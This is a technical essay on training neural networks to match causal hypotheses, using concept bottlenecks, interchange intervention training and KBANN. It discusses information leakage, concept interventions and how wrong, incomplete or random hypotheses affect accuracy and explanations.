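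The arrows describe how information flows through the network and need not match causes in the world. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Swelling would still be a useful concept because it helps predict the grade.

The list does need to contain everything in the input that helps predict the answer. Someone who already knew the true concepts should learn nothing more about the species from seeing the photograph. In symbols,

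I(Y; X | C) = 0

where X is the input, C the true concepts and Y the answer. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given". The concept set is incomplete when I(Y; X | C) is above zero.

Suppose a model of the burglar alarm, y = a AND (b OR c), has a bottleneck with the single concept V = a AND b, as in hypothesis 3, and that all eight inputs are equally common. When V = 1, the alarm should ring. When V = 0, it should ring for only one of the six remaining inputs, (1, 0, 1), which the concept does not distinguish from the other five. The uncertainty about y when V = 0 is 0.65 bits, so I(Y; X | C) = 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.49 bits. The full input provides 0.95 bits about y, so the bottleneck loses about half of that information.

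Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this into a completeness score, I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), which is the share of the available information about Y that the concepts contain. The score is 1 for a complete list and 0.49 for the alarm. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that incomplete lists are normal in practice, because labels are expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will require.

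### Where the missing information goes

Independent training loses the information missing from the concepts. In the alarm example, f learns only from the true value of V, so its best prediction when V = 0 is a 1/6 probability of ringing. The alarm then makes the same mistake as hypothesis 3 and stays silent on (1, 0, 1). Accuracy can suffer much more on real tasks. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained network in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments identified 48% of the birds.

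Joint training can keep the missing information, because a concept score can take any value between 0 and 1. The network could score V like this:

| Inputs | True V | Right answer | Score for V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) | 1 | ring | 0.99 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | ring | 0.04 |
| the other five | 0 | silent | 0.01 |

If we round the scores, the concept is correct every time. But f can also get all eight answers right by ringing whenever the score is above 0.02. Raising one score from 0.01 to 0.04 adds only 0.03 to the concept loss, summed over the eight inputs, while the task loss can fall by as much as 2.70. The total loss is therefore lower with this solution unless λ is above about 88. If f could still learn to use a smaller difference between the scores, the concept loss would rise even less.

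This is an example of leakage, in which a concept's representation carries information beyond the concept's meaning. Havasi and colleagues describe an animal classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If g scores fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, f can tell the two animals apart by comparing the scores. Joint training seems to have caused similar leakage with the x-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), jointly trained networks given only one concept at a time graded arthritis more accurately than a predictor given that concept's true value.

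There are two forms of leakage. Write Cᵢ for the true value of a concept and Ĉᵢ for its representation in the network.

- **Task leakage** occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the representation reveals more about the answer than the concept does. In the alarm example, the score provides 0.95 bits about the answer and the true V only 0.47.
- **Inter-concept leakage** occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so the representation reveals more about another concept than the true concept does. Suppose the concepts are the door sensor b and the window sensor c, which fire independently. The score for b is 0.99 or 0.97 when the door sensor fires and 0.03 or 0.01 when it does not. If the higher value in each pair always means that the window sensor fired, the score for b reveals c completely, although b itself reveals nothing about c.

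*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage for all the concepts together as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information about the answer that the predicted concepts add once the true concepts are known. For the alarm, this is 0.49 bits, exactly the amount missing from the list. The paper estimates leakage by comparing how well two classifiers predict the answer, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true and predicted concepts together.

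Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training also causes leakage, even though g learns without seeing the answers. A concept score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and that distance can help predict the answer.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows that concept scores can carry information about the answer that the concept itself does not. Its example has four clusters of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two clusters, and the right answers from bottom to top are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing the concept does not help to predict the answer. But if the concept predictor g applies the logistic function to the height, the centres of the clusters score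 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and the answer predictor f can learn which scores go with which answer. In the experiment, the scores gave 86% accuracy, and rounding them to 0 or 1 reduced it to 50%.

Rounded scores are called hard concepts, and unrounded ones soft. Rounding removes most leakage, but it also discards information about g's uncertainty. It may not remove enough leakage when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information about the input. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by training with shuffled concept labels. A network that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance.

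### Correcting a concept by hand

In a concept intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept with the correct value, and f recomputes the answer. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that concept to "absent". Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the labels in their data. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale from 0 to 3.

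For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, since someone who sees a red wing also knows that it is not black. Some of their networks passed f an unbounded score instead of a probability. That left no obvious number for "present" or "absent", so they used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also corrects related attributes together.

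Independently trained networks did best when Koh and colleagues corrected every x-ray concept, because f had learned from true concept values. Without corrections, they did slightly worse, because f had to use predicted scores, which it had never seen in training.

If a concept leaks, correcting it can make the answer worse. V is 0 on the input (1, 0, 1), so a careful person would change its score from 0.04 to 0. The alarm would then stop, because the extra 0.04 was the only sign of an open window. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a jointly trained x-ray network with λ = 0.01, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

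A concept intervention sets a concept to its true value for the same input, so the correct output stays the same. Unlike an interchange intervention, it therefore doesn't need a hypothesis with an explicit rule for the correct output.

### Side channels

A designer who suspects that the list of concepts is incomplete can add a side channel, a set of unlabelled activations that carries the missing information to f alongside the concepts. In the alarm example, one extra unit could hold a AND c. Since the extra units have no labels, they have to learn from errors in the final answer, and the labelled concepts may still leak. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unit to a network with a missing concept and found that the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept.

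A side channel also makes concept interventions harder to interpret. As Koh and colleagues point out, it may carry its own version of a listed concept, so correcting the listed concept may not remove the original mistake. Havasi and colleagues reduce leakage by using hard concepts, and add yes-or-no side units for the missing information. They train a small network to guess the side units from the concepts alone. The user can replace the side units with these guesses to get an answer based only on the listed concepts. Comparing predictions with and without the real side units gives an estimate of the completeness score.

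*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also lets the designer specify which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each answer. The method removes all other connections from this part of the network. In the paper's clothing example, "clothes" may influence "tops", and "tops" may influence the answers "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". The concept "tops" cannot distinguish these three garments, so the network needs a side channel to tell them apart. The method restricts this channel during training to encourage the network to rely mainly on the concepts. This design is closer to a full causal hypothesis than an ordinary bottleneck, and the designer can specify the wrong links as well as the wrong concepts.

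### Labelling steps without a bottleneck

Intermediate labels can also guide a network that has no bottleneck. An auxiliary classifier is a small additional model that predicts the value of an intermediate step from a hidden layer. Training it also updates the network's weights, so the layer learns to represent that step in a form the classifier can use. If the network's weights stayed fixed, the classifier would be a probe, which measures what a layer contains without changing it. In the task with four handwritten digits, Geiger and colleagues divided an early layer into quarters and trained a classifier on each quarter to identify the digit below it.

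The network can compute its final answer without using the classifiers' predictions. An incomplete list of concepts therefore need not reduce accuracy, because the network can still use information the list omits. But changing a classifier's prediction does not change the answer, so a person cannot correct the network this way.

Transformers can learn intermediate steps as text. For example, the training text for adding 4, 5 and 3 might read "4 + 5 = 9, 9 + 3 = 12". The network learns to predict each piece of the text from what comes before, so the loss covers the steps as well as the answer. During training, the earlier steps always come from the training text, but in use the network continues from steps it wrote itself, which may contain mistakes. This resembles independent training, where f learns from true concepts but later receives predicted ones.

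Written steps are not a strict bottleneck, because the network can usually still use the question when it produces the answer. It can also use the activations at each earlier step, which may contain more information than the written symbols. Suppose a network solves 4 + 5 + 3 by writing "4 + 5 = 9, 9 + 3 = 12". One way to test whether it uses the written sum is to change both 9s to 8 and see whether the answer becomes 11 or stays at 12. Researchers can also impose a wrong hypothesis directly by putting deliberate errors in the training steps.

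### Present in the network or used by it

Labels for an intermediate step require a network to represent certain information, but interchange intervention training requires the network to use it. Suppose an alarm network stores b OR c in one unit, where an auxiliary classifier reads it perfectly, but computes its answer from other units that store a AND b and a AND c. This network gets both the intermediate labels and the task labels right. But swapping the first unit's value between inputs never changes the answer, so the network fails every swap for which hypothesis 1 predicts a change.

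Geiger and colleagues saw a similar difference with the four digits, using a correct hypothesis. On the training data, interchange intervention accuracy was 88.8% after ordinary training and 89.4% with auxiliary classifiers, but 99.0% after interchange intervention training.

A concept bottleneck falls between the two methods. The answer has to depend on the concept units, but it may depend on information leaked into them rather than on what the concepts mean. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds a loss that trains the network to answer correctly after someone sets the concepts to their true values. This encourages f to use the concepts as intended. Unlike interchange intervention training, however, it only covers combinations of concept values that occur in the data.

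The difference matters when the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the alarm hypothesis uses the wrong rule V = b AND c, followed by y = a AND V, and each method fits its intermediate labels or swaps perfectly. The table shows the fewest wrong answers that a network with enough capacity can give under each method. The bottlenecks use a and V as their concepts.

| Training method | Fewest wrong answers out of 8 | Reason |
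|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary classifier for V | 0 | the answer need not use V |
| Joint bottleneck with soft concepts | 0 | the scores can leak b OR c |
| Independent bottleneck | 1 | f learns to ring whenever a = 1 |
| Interchange intervention training | 2 | the network has to follow y = a AND V |

The independent bottleneck gets one more answer right than the hypothesis does, because f learns its own rule for the answer, which makes up for part of the error in V. When interchange intervention training reaches zero swap loss, the network can't make up for the error this way, but this is the only one of the four methods that guarantees the hypothesis is true of the finished network.

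## Four views of what a wrong hypothesis does

The training method determines how far a network can depart from a wrong hypothesis, but not whether it will or what happens to the explanation if it does. Researchers hold four views on these questions, developed for different training methods.

### The data correct the errors

The most optimistic view comes from *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994), which begins with two ways to teach someone to recognise a class of objects: stating a definition or showing many examples. Hand-written rules for a real task are almost never complete and correct. Examples alone can contain misleading coincidences, and may include few or no rare cases. A learner with both should do better than one with either alone, because a rule can cover a rare case that no example shows, and an example can expose an error in a rule.

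Their method uses the rules to set a network's starting weights. Each intermediate conclusion becomes an internal unit with strong connections to the conditions it depends on. They also add very weak connections to inputs that the rules never mention, then train the network on examples as usual. Under hypothesis 3, for instance, the alarm rings when a AND b, so the network would start with a unit connected strongly to a and b and very weakly to the window sensor c. The unit gives the wrong output for (1, 0, 1), so training on that example strengthens the connection to c. The unit could end up ringing whenever 2a + b + c exceeds 2.5, which is right for all eight inputs.

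This only works if a mistake produces a large enough correction. A network built from rules gives confident answers from the start, even when they are wrong. With squared error, then the standard choice, the correction for an output p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is nearly zero when p is close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy, which removes this factor, so that confident mistakes get the largest corrections.

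Towell and Shavlik write elsewhere that the inserted knowledge "need be neither complete nor correct". But they also conclude that it is "better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false", and they suspect that when examples are plentiful, rules can hold a network back by keeping it away from a very different solution.

Their optimism is also about the network's accuracy, not about explaining it. Once training has changed the weights, the original rules no longer describe the network, and Towell and Shavlik concede that people cannot understand what it has learned. They developed a separate method for extracting revised rules. They also discuss penalising large changes from the starting weights, which keeps the network closer to the rules but limits how much the data can correct them.

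Geiger and colleagues similarly hope that interchange intervention training will let human insight make up for gaps in the data while the network still learns from examples. Their hypotheses leave a lot for the network to learn. In the task with four handwritten digits, the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The hypothesis specifies that rule, but the network has to learn from the images how to recognise a digit.

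The data can therefore fill in details that the hypothesis omits. Correcting a false rule is harder, because the hypothesis supplies labels throughout training instead of only setting the starting weights. Geiger and colleagues tested hypotheses that give the right answers, and do not argue that the data would correct a false one.

### The network needs a way round the hypothesis

Espinosa Zarlenga focuses on incomplete hypotheses, and in practice nearly all hypotheses are incomplete. Suppose a concept bottleneck has to recognise reptiles, but "scales" is not on its list of concepts. If the answer depends strictly on the listed concepts, more training examples won't help, because the missing information never reaches the part of the network that gives the answer. Towell and Shavlik's networks avoid this problem because they include weak connections that training can strengthen.

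One remedy is to use a large pretrained model to find the missing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that networks built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, so their concept lists must also be incomplete. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that covers the subject, and a specialised task may have neither.

Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability, and infers that nobody will use a concept model that is much less accurate than the alternative. Designers must then either give up on concept models for most real tasks or let some information bypass the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers a controlled bypass, called benign leakage, in which the missing information is passed along with the concepts but doesn't interfere when a person corrects one of them.

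The resulting explanation is only partial, since the answer also depends on unnamed information. Espinosa Zarlenga finds this acceptable because experts often explain their decisions only partially, and because a strict network with the same incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either. The second reason is questionable. If a strict network's answers depend only on the listed concepts, those concepts do explain its answers, including the wrong ones, even though they don't explain the task.

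An older argument goes much further. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes 70 years of AI research as a series of defeats for built-in human knowledge:

- **Chess:** researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.
- **Go:** the same thing happened about 20 years later, when search and learning from self-play overtook programs based on human knowledge.
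- **Speech recognition:** statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
- **Vision:** neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back. It tends to complicate methods, making it harder for them to use growing computing power, and it takes up researchers' time. Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should therefore build in only general methods that can discover those contents.

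Espinosa Zarlenga wants to keep human concepts but let the network bypass them, whereas Sutton would rather not build them in. Sutton objects to building in correct knowledge as well as incomplete knowledge. The objection concerns decades of research with growing computing power, so it does not imply that a particular network, trained on a fixed set of data, will do worse with a hypothesis than without one. Sutton even grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term".

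Sutton measures success only by performance, while the designers of concept models also want people to read and correct the intermediate steps. Some built-in structure has survived even in Sutton's examples. Modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same operation at every position in a picture. Convolution builds in a human assumption about images, though a far more general one than a list of bird features.

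### The hypothesis holds only where someone checks

Other researchers see the leakage that Espinosa Zarlenga proposes to control as the main danger. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue that a leaky network gives only the illusion of being interpretable. Their argument is that training rewards hidden information, because it improves the answers and barely affects the match with the concept labels, as when the alarm signalled an open window through its score for V.

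Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical network that recommends cancer treatment. Its concepts are features that doctors can see in a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. But if the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on the rest of the body, which none of these concepts describes. Training may then lead the network to encode signs of spread in its score for the tumour's appearance. A doctor who reads that score will misunderstand the recommendation, and correcting the score may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to how the tumour looks.

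Mahinpei, Margeloiu, Havasi and their co-authors, whose work on leakage came up earlier, share this view. Espinosa Zarlenga, who takes the opposing view, attributes two main claims to them: that a network with leaky concepts no longer bases its answers only on concepts that people know, and that correcting such a concept can have unpredictable effects. A few researchers, including Marconato and colleagues, also consider leakage a safety risk. The leaked information may include shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but fail elsewhere.

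Espinosa Zarlenga replies that shortcuts affect neural networks of every kind, and that nobody can test whether leakage makes a network less interpretable without first defining "interpretable". Parisini and colleagues define a concept model as interpretable if each output can be traced to the values of meaningful concepts, a standard that a network relying on leakage fails to meet. The remaining disagreement is about whether people need an explanation that meets this standard or whether a partial one is enough.

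An incomplete list of concepts is only one of the causes of leakage that Parisini and colleagues identify. The others are concept representations that can hold too much information, too little training on the concept labels, and an unsuitable answer predictor. If the answer predictor is too simple to combine the concepts correctly, the earlier part of the network can combine them and pass the result along in the scores. Leakage could therefore hide a wrong rule as well as a missing variable. But finding leakage does not prove that the hypothesis was wrong, because Parisini and colleagues also found it in a toy task whose two concepts fully determined the answer.

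These researchers discuss concept models, but similar reasoning applies to interchange intervention training when the trainer checks only a sample of swaps. The contrived alarm network with two copies of its input is an example. Still, swaps leave less room for this than concept labels do.

### The content of the hypothesis hardly matters

Training a network with a hypothesis may improve its performance for reasons unrelated to what the hypothesis claims. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, argue that this happened with networks that answer questions about pictures. Such networks often guess from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others in the training data. Other researchers had trained them to rely on the parts of each picture that people considered relevant. Accuracy then rose on a test with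 different common answers, and the improvement seemed to come from using the right parts of the picture.

Shrestha and colleagues instead attribute the gain to regularisation, the general name for measures that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. In their view, the extra training goal made the training data harder to fit, which weakened the network's tendency to guess. If they are right, other cues should work about as well as the human ones, and irrelevant or random regions did. They still think it worthwhile to make networks use the right parts of a picture, but they want better tests of success. They point out that a network that used the right parts should also do well on its training data.

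These cues only resemble a causal hypothesis, since they specify where to look and not what to compute. Written intermediate steps are closer to one. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write out the steps of a search algorithm before giving a path through a maze. They argue that the steps help because they follow a consistent pattern, whether or not they are correct. Their main evidence is that steps copied from unrelated mazes helped about as much as the right ones.

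Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, extend the argument to the text that language models produce before answering. Let T be a problem and E the extra text. The text helps if

P(right answer, given T and E) > P(right answer, given T alone).

This inequality can hold even if E makes no sense to a person or doesn't describe how the model reaches its answer. Kambhampati and colleagues call this account speculative. They accept that some passages may be readable as reasoning, but think users can't rely on this. They also warn that humanlike text makes people more willing to believe wrong answers, and recommend checking the answer itself.

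On this view, making the steps readable can even make a model perform worse. Kambhampati and colleagues point to R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose intermediate text mixed English and Chinese. They report that its answers became less accurate when DeepSeek retrained it on carefully chosen English text.

The two explanations for why content hardly matters differ on whether the hypothesis needs to be consistent. Shrestha and colleagues found that random regions helped even when they changed throughout training, so consistency was unnecessary. Valmeekam and colleagues found that mixing correct steps with steps from other mazes could be worse than using either kind alone. A hypothesis that fits only some training examples might therefore be harmless if the benefit comes from regularisation, but harmful if it comes from a consistent pattern.

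Both explanations also depend on a training method that lets the network ignore the content. Interchange intervention training does not allow this once the swap loss is zero.

### Where the views conflict

Differences in how strictly the methods enforce the hypothesis explain much of the disagreement. Towell and Shavlik's rules only set the starting weights, so the data can correct them. A strict bottleneck blocks any information that its concepts don't capture, so accuracy falls, as Espinosa Zarlenga expects. Both views can be right, and Towell and Shavlik also suspect that rules can limit a network.

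Espinosa Zarlenga and Parisini and colleagues also largely agree about the mechanism. Both expect a network with an incomplete list of concepts to regain accuracy by passing extra information to the answer. They disagree about whether designers can keep that information separate enough from the concepts for people to rely on the explanation and correct it safely.

The views differ most on why a hypothesis helps. If Towell and Shavlik are right, the benefit should shrink as the hypothesis gets worse, and a completely false one should do more harm than good. If the content hardly matters, a random hypothesis should help about as much as a correct one. Under both explanations, a correct hypothesis should work better than none, so an experiment that compares only those two conditions can't distinguish them. It also has to test wrong and random hypotheses.

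The table shows what each view predicts when the hypothesis is wrong. None of these researchers addresses all four questions, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Accuracy | Generalisation to new conditions | Truth of the explanation | Can people detect the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data correct the errors | Little loss if the hypothesis is roughly right, harm if it is badly false | Better than with no hypothesis when examples are few, but less so as errors increase | The original hypothesis becomes outdated, and someone has to extract a new one | Yes, by comparing the extracted rules with the original ones |
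| The network needs a way round the hypothesis | Falls if the network has to follow the hypothesis strictly, recovers with a way round it | Depends on what information gets round the hypothesis | Partial: it covers the named concepts but not the rest | Yes, because a strict network is less accurate than an unrestricted one |
| The hypothesis holds only where someone checks | Little or no loss | At risk, because the hidden information may include shortcuts | False, even though the concept labels match | Not from accuracy or concept labels, only by intervening or measuring leakage |
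| The content of the hypothesis hardly matters | About the same as with a correct hypothesis | About the same gain from correct, wrong and random hypotheses | No reason to expect it to be true, even if the hypothesis is correct for the task | Not from performance, only by checking the steps themselves |

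## Does a wrong hypothesis lower accuracy?

Towell and Shavlik ran one of the few experiments in which researchers deliberately damaged a hypothesis and then measured accuracy. Their method, KBANN, turns a hypothesis written as rules into a network's starting weights. The rules were poor even before the damage, yet they made the trained network more accurate.

### Rules that matched nothing

KBANN gives the conclusion of each rule its own unit. Links from conditions that must be true have a weight of 4, and links from conditions that must be false have a weight of −4. If a rule requires P conditions to be true at once, the unit's threshold is 4 × (P − ½), so the threshold for a AND b is 6. When a and b are both 1, the unit receives 8, which is 2 above the threshold, and the logistic function converts that 2 into an output of 0.88. When only one of them is 1, the unit receives 4 and outputs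 0.12. If any one of several conditions is enough, the threshold is 2, so a single active link can exceed it.

The main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before genes. The data were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. A colleague had taken 14 rules from the biological literature. They required particular patterns of letters at two sites where a protein binds to the DNA, and a further pattern related to the DNA's shape. No sequence met all these requirements, so the rules classified every sequence as a non-promoter and were right about only half of them.

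After training, the KBANN network made fewer errors than every other method in the comparison. These included an ordinary neural network, five other methods that learned only from examples, and two techniques that biologists had proposed. It also beat three methods that combined rules with examples. With 80 training sequences, its error rate was 7.5%, compared with 14.2% for one of these. (The designers of one competing method had reported only four errors on the 106 sequences, a result that Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce.)

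Rules that fail as a whole can still have parts that are nearly right. One rule requires the six letters TTGACA at a fixed position. A sequence with five of the six letters gives the rule's unit an input of 20, which is below its threshold of 22, so the output is only 0.12. If training lowers the threshold to 18, the output rises to 0.88. The rule already specifies the position and the letters, so training only has to relax a requirement that was too strict.

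The rules helped most when examples were scarce. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's with small training sets, and about four points lower with the largest set of promoters. The second task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches of DNA that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. The rules for this task classified 61% of the examples correctly, mostly by answering "neither kind of junction". KBANN's advantage on this task eventually disappeared, and with the most training data, about 2,400 examples, its error rate was two points higher than the ordinary network's.

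Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons for this. The splice-junction rules had few intermediate steps, so they gave the network little to build on. They also suspect that rules can hold a network back when examples are plentiful. The gap was small, and its direction depended on how errors were counted. With 900 examples, KBANN was 1.2 points worse on a simple average, but slightly better when an error counted only if the network made it in most of the repeated runs.

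### Damaging the rules on purpose

Towell and Shavlik then added errors to the promoter rules. They went through every condition in every rule and, with a probability of up to 50%, either deleted it, reversed it so that a required letter became a forbidden one, or added an irrelevant condition to the same rule. In separate tests, they deleted whole rules or added random ones. They repeated each kind of damage four times, trained a network from each damaged set of rules, and compared the results with those of an ordinary network that had no rules.

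| Damage to the rules | Result compared with an ordinary network |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant conditions added | Still better at 50%, the highest rate tested |
| Conditions deleted | Less harmful than reversing conditions |
| Conditions reversed | Worse once the rate reached 30% |
| Whole rules deleted | Still better with up to 10% of the rules missing |
| Random rules added | Little effect on accuracy |

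When Towell and Shavlik mixed the first three kinds of damage, the result was close to the average of the three. All these rates exclude the errors that the rules already contained.

The result for random rules is weaker evidence than the result for irrelevant conditions, because many of the random rules probably never matched any of the 106 sequences. These rules had four conditions on average, and each condition named one of four possible letters, so a typical rule would match only one sequence in 256. The irrelevant conditions, in contrast, changed rules that the network was using.

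The starting weights help explain why reversed conditions did the most harm. The weight for an irrelevant condition starts at 4 and should be 0, while the weight for a reversed condition starts at −4 and should be 4, so it has to move twice as far. Until that weight passes zero, evidence for a promoter counts as evidence against one.

Deleting conditions did more harm than adding irrelevant ones, probably because a missing condition is harder to identify. The distance the weights have to move can't explain the difference, since a deleted condition's weight has to rise from near 0 to 4, about as far as an irrelevant condition's weight has to fall. An irrelevant condition already has a strong link that affects the output whenever its letter appears, and training has to weaken that link. To restore a deleted condition, training has to identify the right input among 228 (four possible letters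 at each of 57 positions) from only about 100 examples. Deleting a whole rule is worse still, because the network also loses the unit that would have combined the conditions.

These results suggest that the content of a hypothesis matters. Reversing 30% of the conditions removed the benefit, which should not have happened if the rules helped only by making training harder or more regular. In another test that supports this conclusion, Towell and Shavlik kept the layout of units and links that the rules had produced but replaced the starting weights with random ones. The resulting network was no more accurate than an ordinary one.

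### Missing links and extra links

KBANN's rules affect only the start of training. *Neural Bayesian Network Understudy* (Rabaey, De Boom and Demeester, 2022) tested wrong hypotheses that influenced the network throughout training. The hypothesis was a graph of seven yes-or-no variables, including smoking, bronchitis, lung cancer and the result of an x-ray. Arrows showed which variables directly affect which others, but not how. The network had to estimate the probability of any variable from any selection of the others.

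Wherever a graph has no arrow between two variables, it implies that one of them provides no information about the other once certain further variables are known. The correct graph implied 191 of these independence relations. Rabaey and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty for violating them. If X should be independent of Y given a set of variables A, the penalty is

average over all values x of [P(X = x, given A and Y = y) − P(X = x, given A and Y = y′)]²

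where y and y′ are two different values of Y, and P is the probability that the network predicts. The penalty is zero when changing Y makes no difference to the prediction. Other networks learned the same relations from altered data, in which a random value replaced the value of any variable that the graph treated as irrelevant.

To test wrong hypotheses, Rabaey and colleagues made ten altered graphs, each with one arrow added or removed. They trained the networks on 100 cases generated from the correct graph. Removing an arrow made the networks' errors vary more from one set of training cases to another. Adding an arrow seemed to do no harm. Both results also held for a conventional Bayesian network, a statistical model that follows the graph exactly, so they don't seem peculiar to neural networks. This was a single small example, though, and the main effect they report is greater variation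 rather than a large drop in average accuracy.

A missing arrow does more harm than an unnecessary one because it is a stronger assumption. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer allows the risk to differ between smokers and non-smokers, but does not require it to. Leaving out the arrow means the risk must be the same. In the model that generated the data, half of the people smoke, and lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. If a network has to treat smoking and lung cancer as unrelated, its best estimate is 5.5% for everyone, and more data will not improve it. If the arrow is unnecessary, the network can learn from the data that the two risks are equal. The main drawback is that it has more to estimate from the same number of cases.

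This reasoning applies to hypotheses that consist only of arrows. In interchange intervention training, hypotheses also include rules, so they specify what an extra link does. In the earlier alarm example, the extra link in y = a AND (V OR b) happened to leave all the ordinary answers unchanged. But if the rule were y = (a AND V) OR b, the alarm would ring on two inputs where the master switch is off.

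### Incomplete concepts and wrong labels

A strict concept bottleneck can be much less accurate when it lacks important concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's strict network with 22 bird concepts identified 47.6% of the birds, while a network with the same concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled units identified 73.3%. The hypothesis in this case was incomplete, but no part of it was deliberately false.

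The two networks were almost equally good at recognising the concepts. On a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the strict network scored 93.9% and the side-channel network 93.7%, so poor concept learning does not explain the strict network's failure. Even when Espinosa Zarlenga replaced all 22 of its predicted concepts with their true values, the strict network did worse than the side-channel network did after only some corrections.

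The length of the concept list seems to matter more than the bottleneck. With 112 concepts, the strict networks of Koh and colleagues identified 76% of the birds, though in a different set-up. The side channel may not account for the whole gain from 47.6% to 73.3%, because the network with the side channel also had Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss for corrected concepts. The gain also doesn't show whether the concepts still explain the network's answers.

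Wrong concept labels are a different problem, and their effect depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. To see why in the alarm example, suppose an independently trained bottleneck uses the concepts a and V = b OR c, all eight inputs are equally common, and there are plenty of training examples.

- **Random mistakes:** if labellers get V wrong in 20% of cases, the concept predictor g learns to give V a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false. Rounding these scores gives the right value every time. The answer predictor f learns from the noisy labels. When the switch is on and the label for V is 0, the alarm should ring in 43% of cases, so f learns to stay silent, which is correct when V really is 0. All eight answers are right. But if the labellers are wrong more than 25% of the time, this share rises above half. The alarm then rings whenever the switch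 is on, which is wrong for one input.
- **Systematic mistakes:** if labellers never notice the window sensor, they record V as 1 only when the door sensor fires. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) then have the same labels but need different answers. The network has to get one of them wrong, no matter how many examples it sees.

More data can average out random mistakes, up to a point, but systematic mistakes have the same effect as a missing variable. Joint training might avoid the error by leaking information about the window sensor through the score for V.

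### Variables in the wrong place

A correct hypothesis can also lose its value if the trainer assigns its variables to the wrong part of the network. Geiger and colleagues saw this when training BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their hypothesis had one intermediate variable, the relation between the verb phrases of the two sentences. For example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". They assigned this variable to the activations above the verb in the first sentence, trying layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

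Accuracy was almost perfect with layer 6 or any later layer, but lower with the first few layers. This is probably because the activations above one word can't represent a relation between the two sentences until they contain information from both. Each layer of BERT can bring in more of that information, and one or two layers may not be enough.

The task with four handwritten digits had the opposite problem, since layers near the output did not work. By that point, the network may have combined information from the four corners of the picture, leaving no separate representation of each digit to swap. So a variable can be matched to a layer that is too early, before the information is available, or too late, after the network has mixed it with other information.

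The BERT experiment compares only good locations with bad ones, so even a bad location might be no worse than ordinary training, which had reached about 90% on this task in earlier work. Wadhwa and colleagues provide better evidence that a wrong alignment can be worse than none. They paired attention heads at random, and students trained that way did worse than students that learned from the teacher's answers alone.

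### The cost of imposing any hypothesis

Training a network to match any hypothesis, even a correct one, could lower its accuracy, because it restricts how the network can solve the task. So if a network trained to match a wrong hypothesis is less accurate than an ordinary network, the reason may not be that the hypothesis is wrong. To tell, an experiment needs to compare that network with both a network trained to match a correct hypothesis and one trained without a hypothesis.

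Training a network to match a correct hypothesis does not necessarily lower its accuracy. On the training data for the four-digit task, Geiger and colleagues' network was right 99.6% of the time after interchange intervention training and 99.1% after ordinary training.

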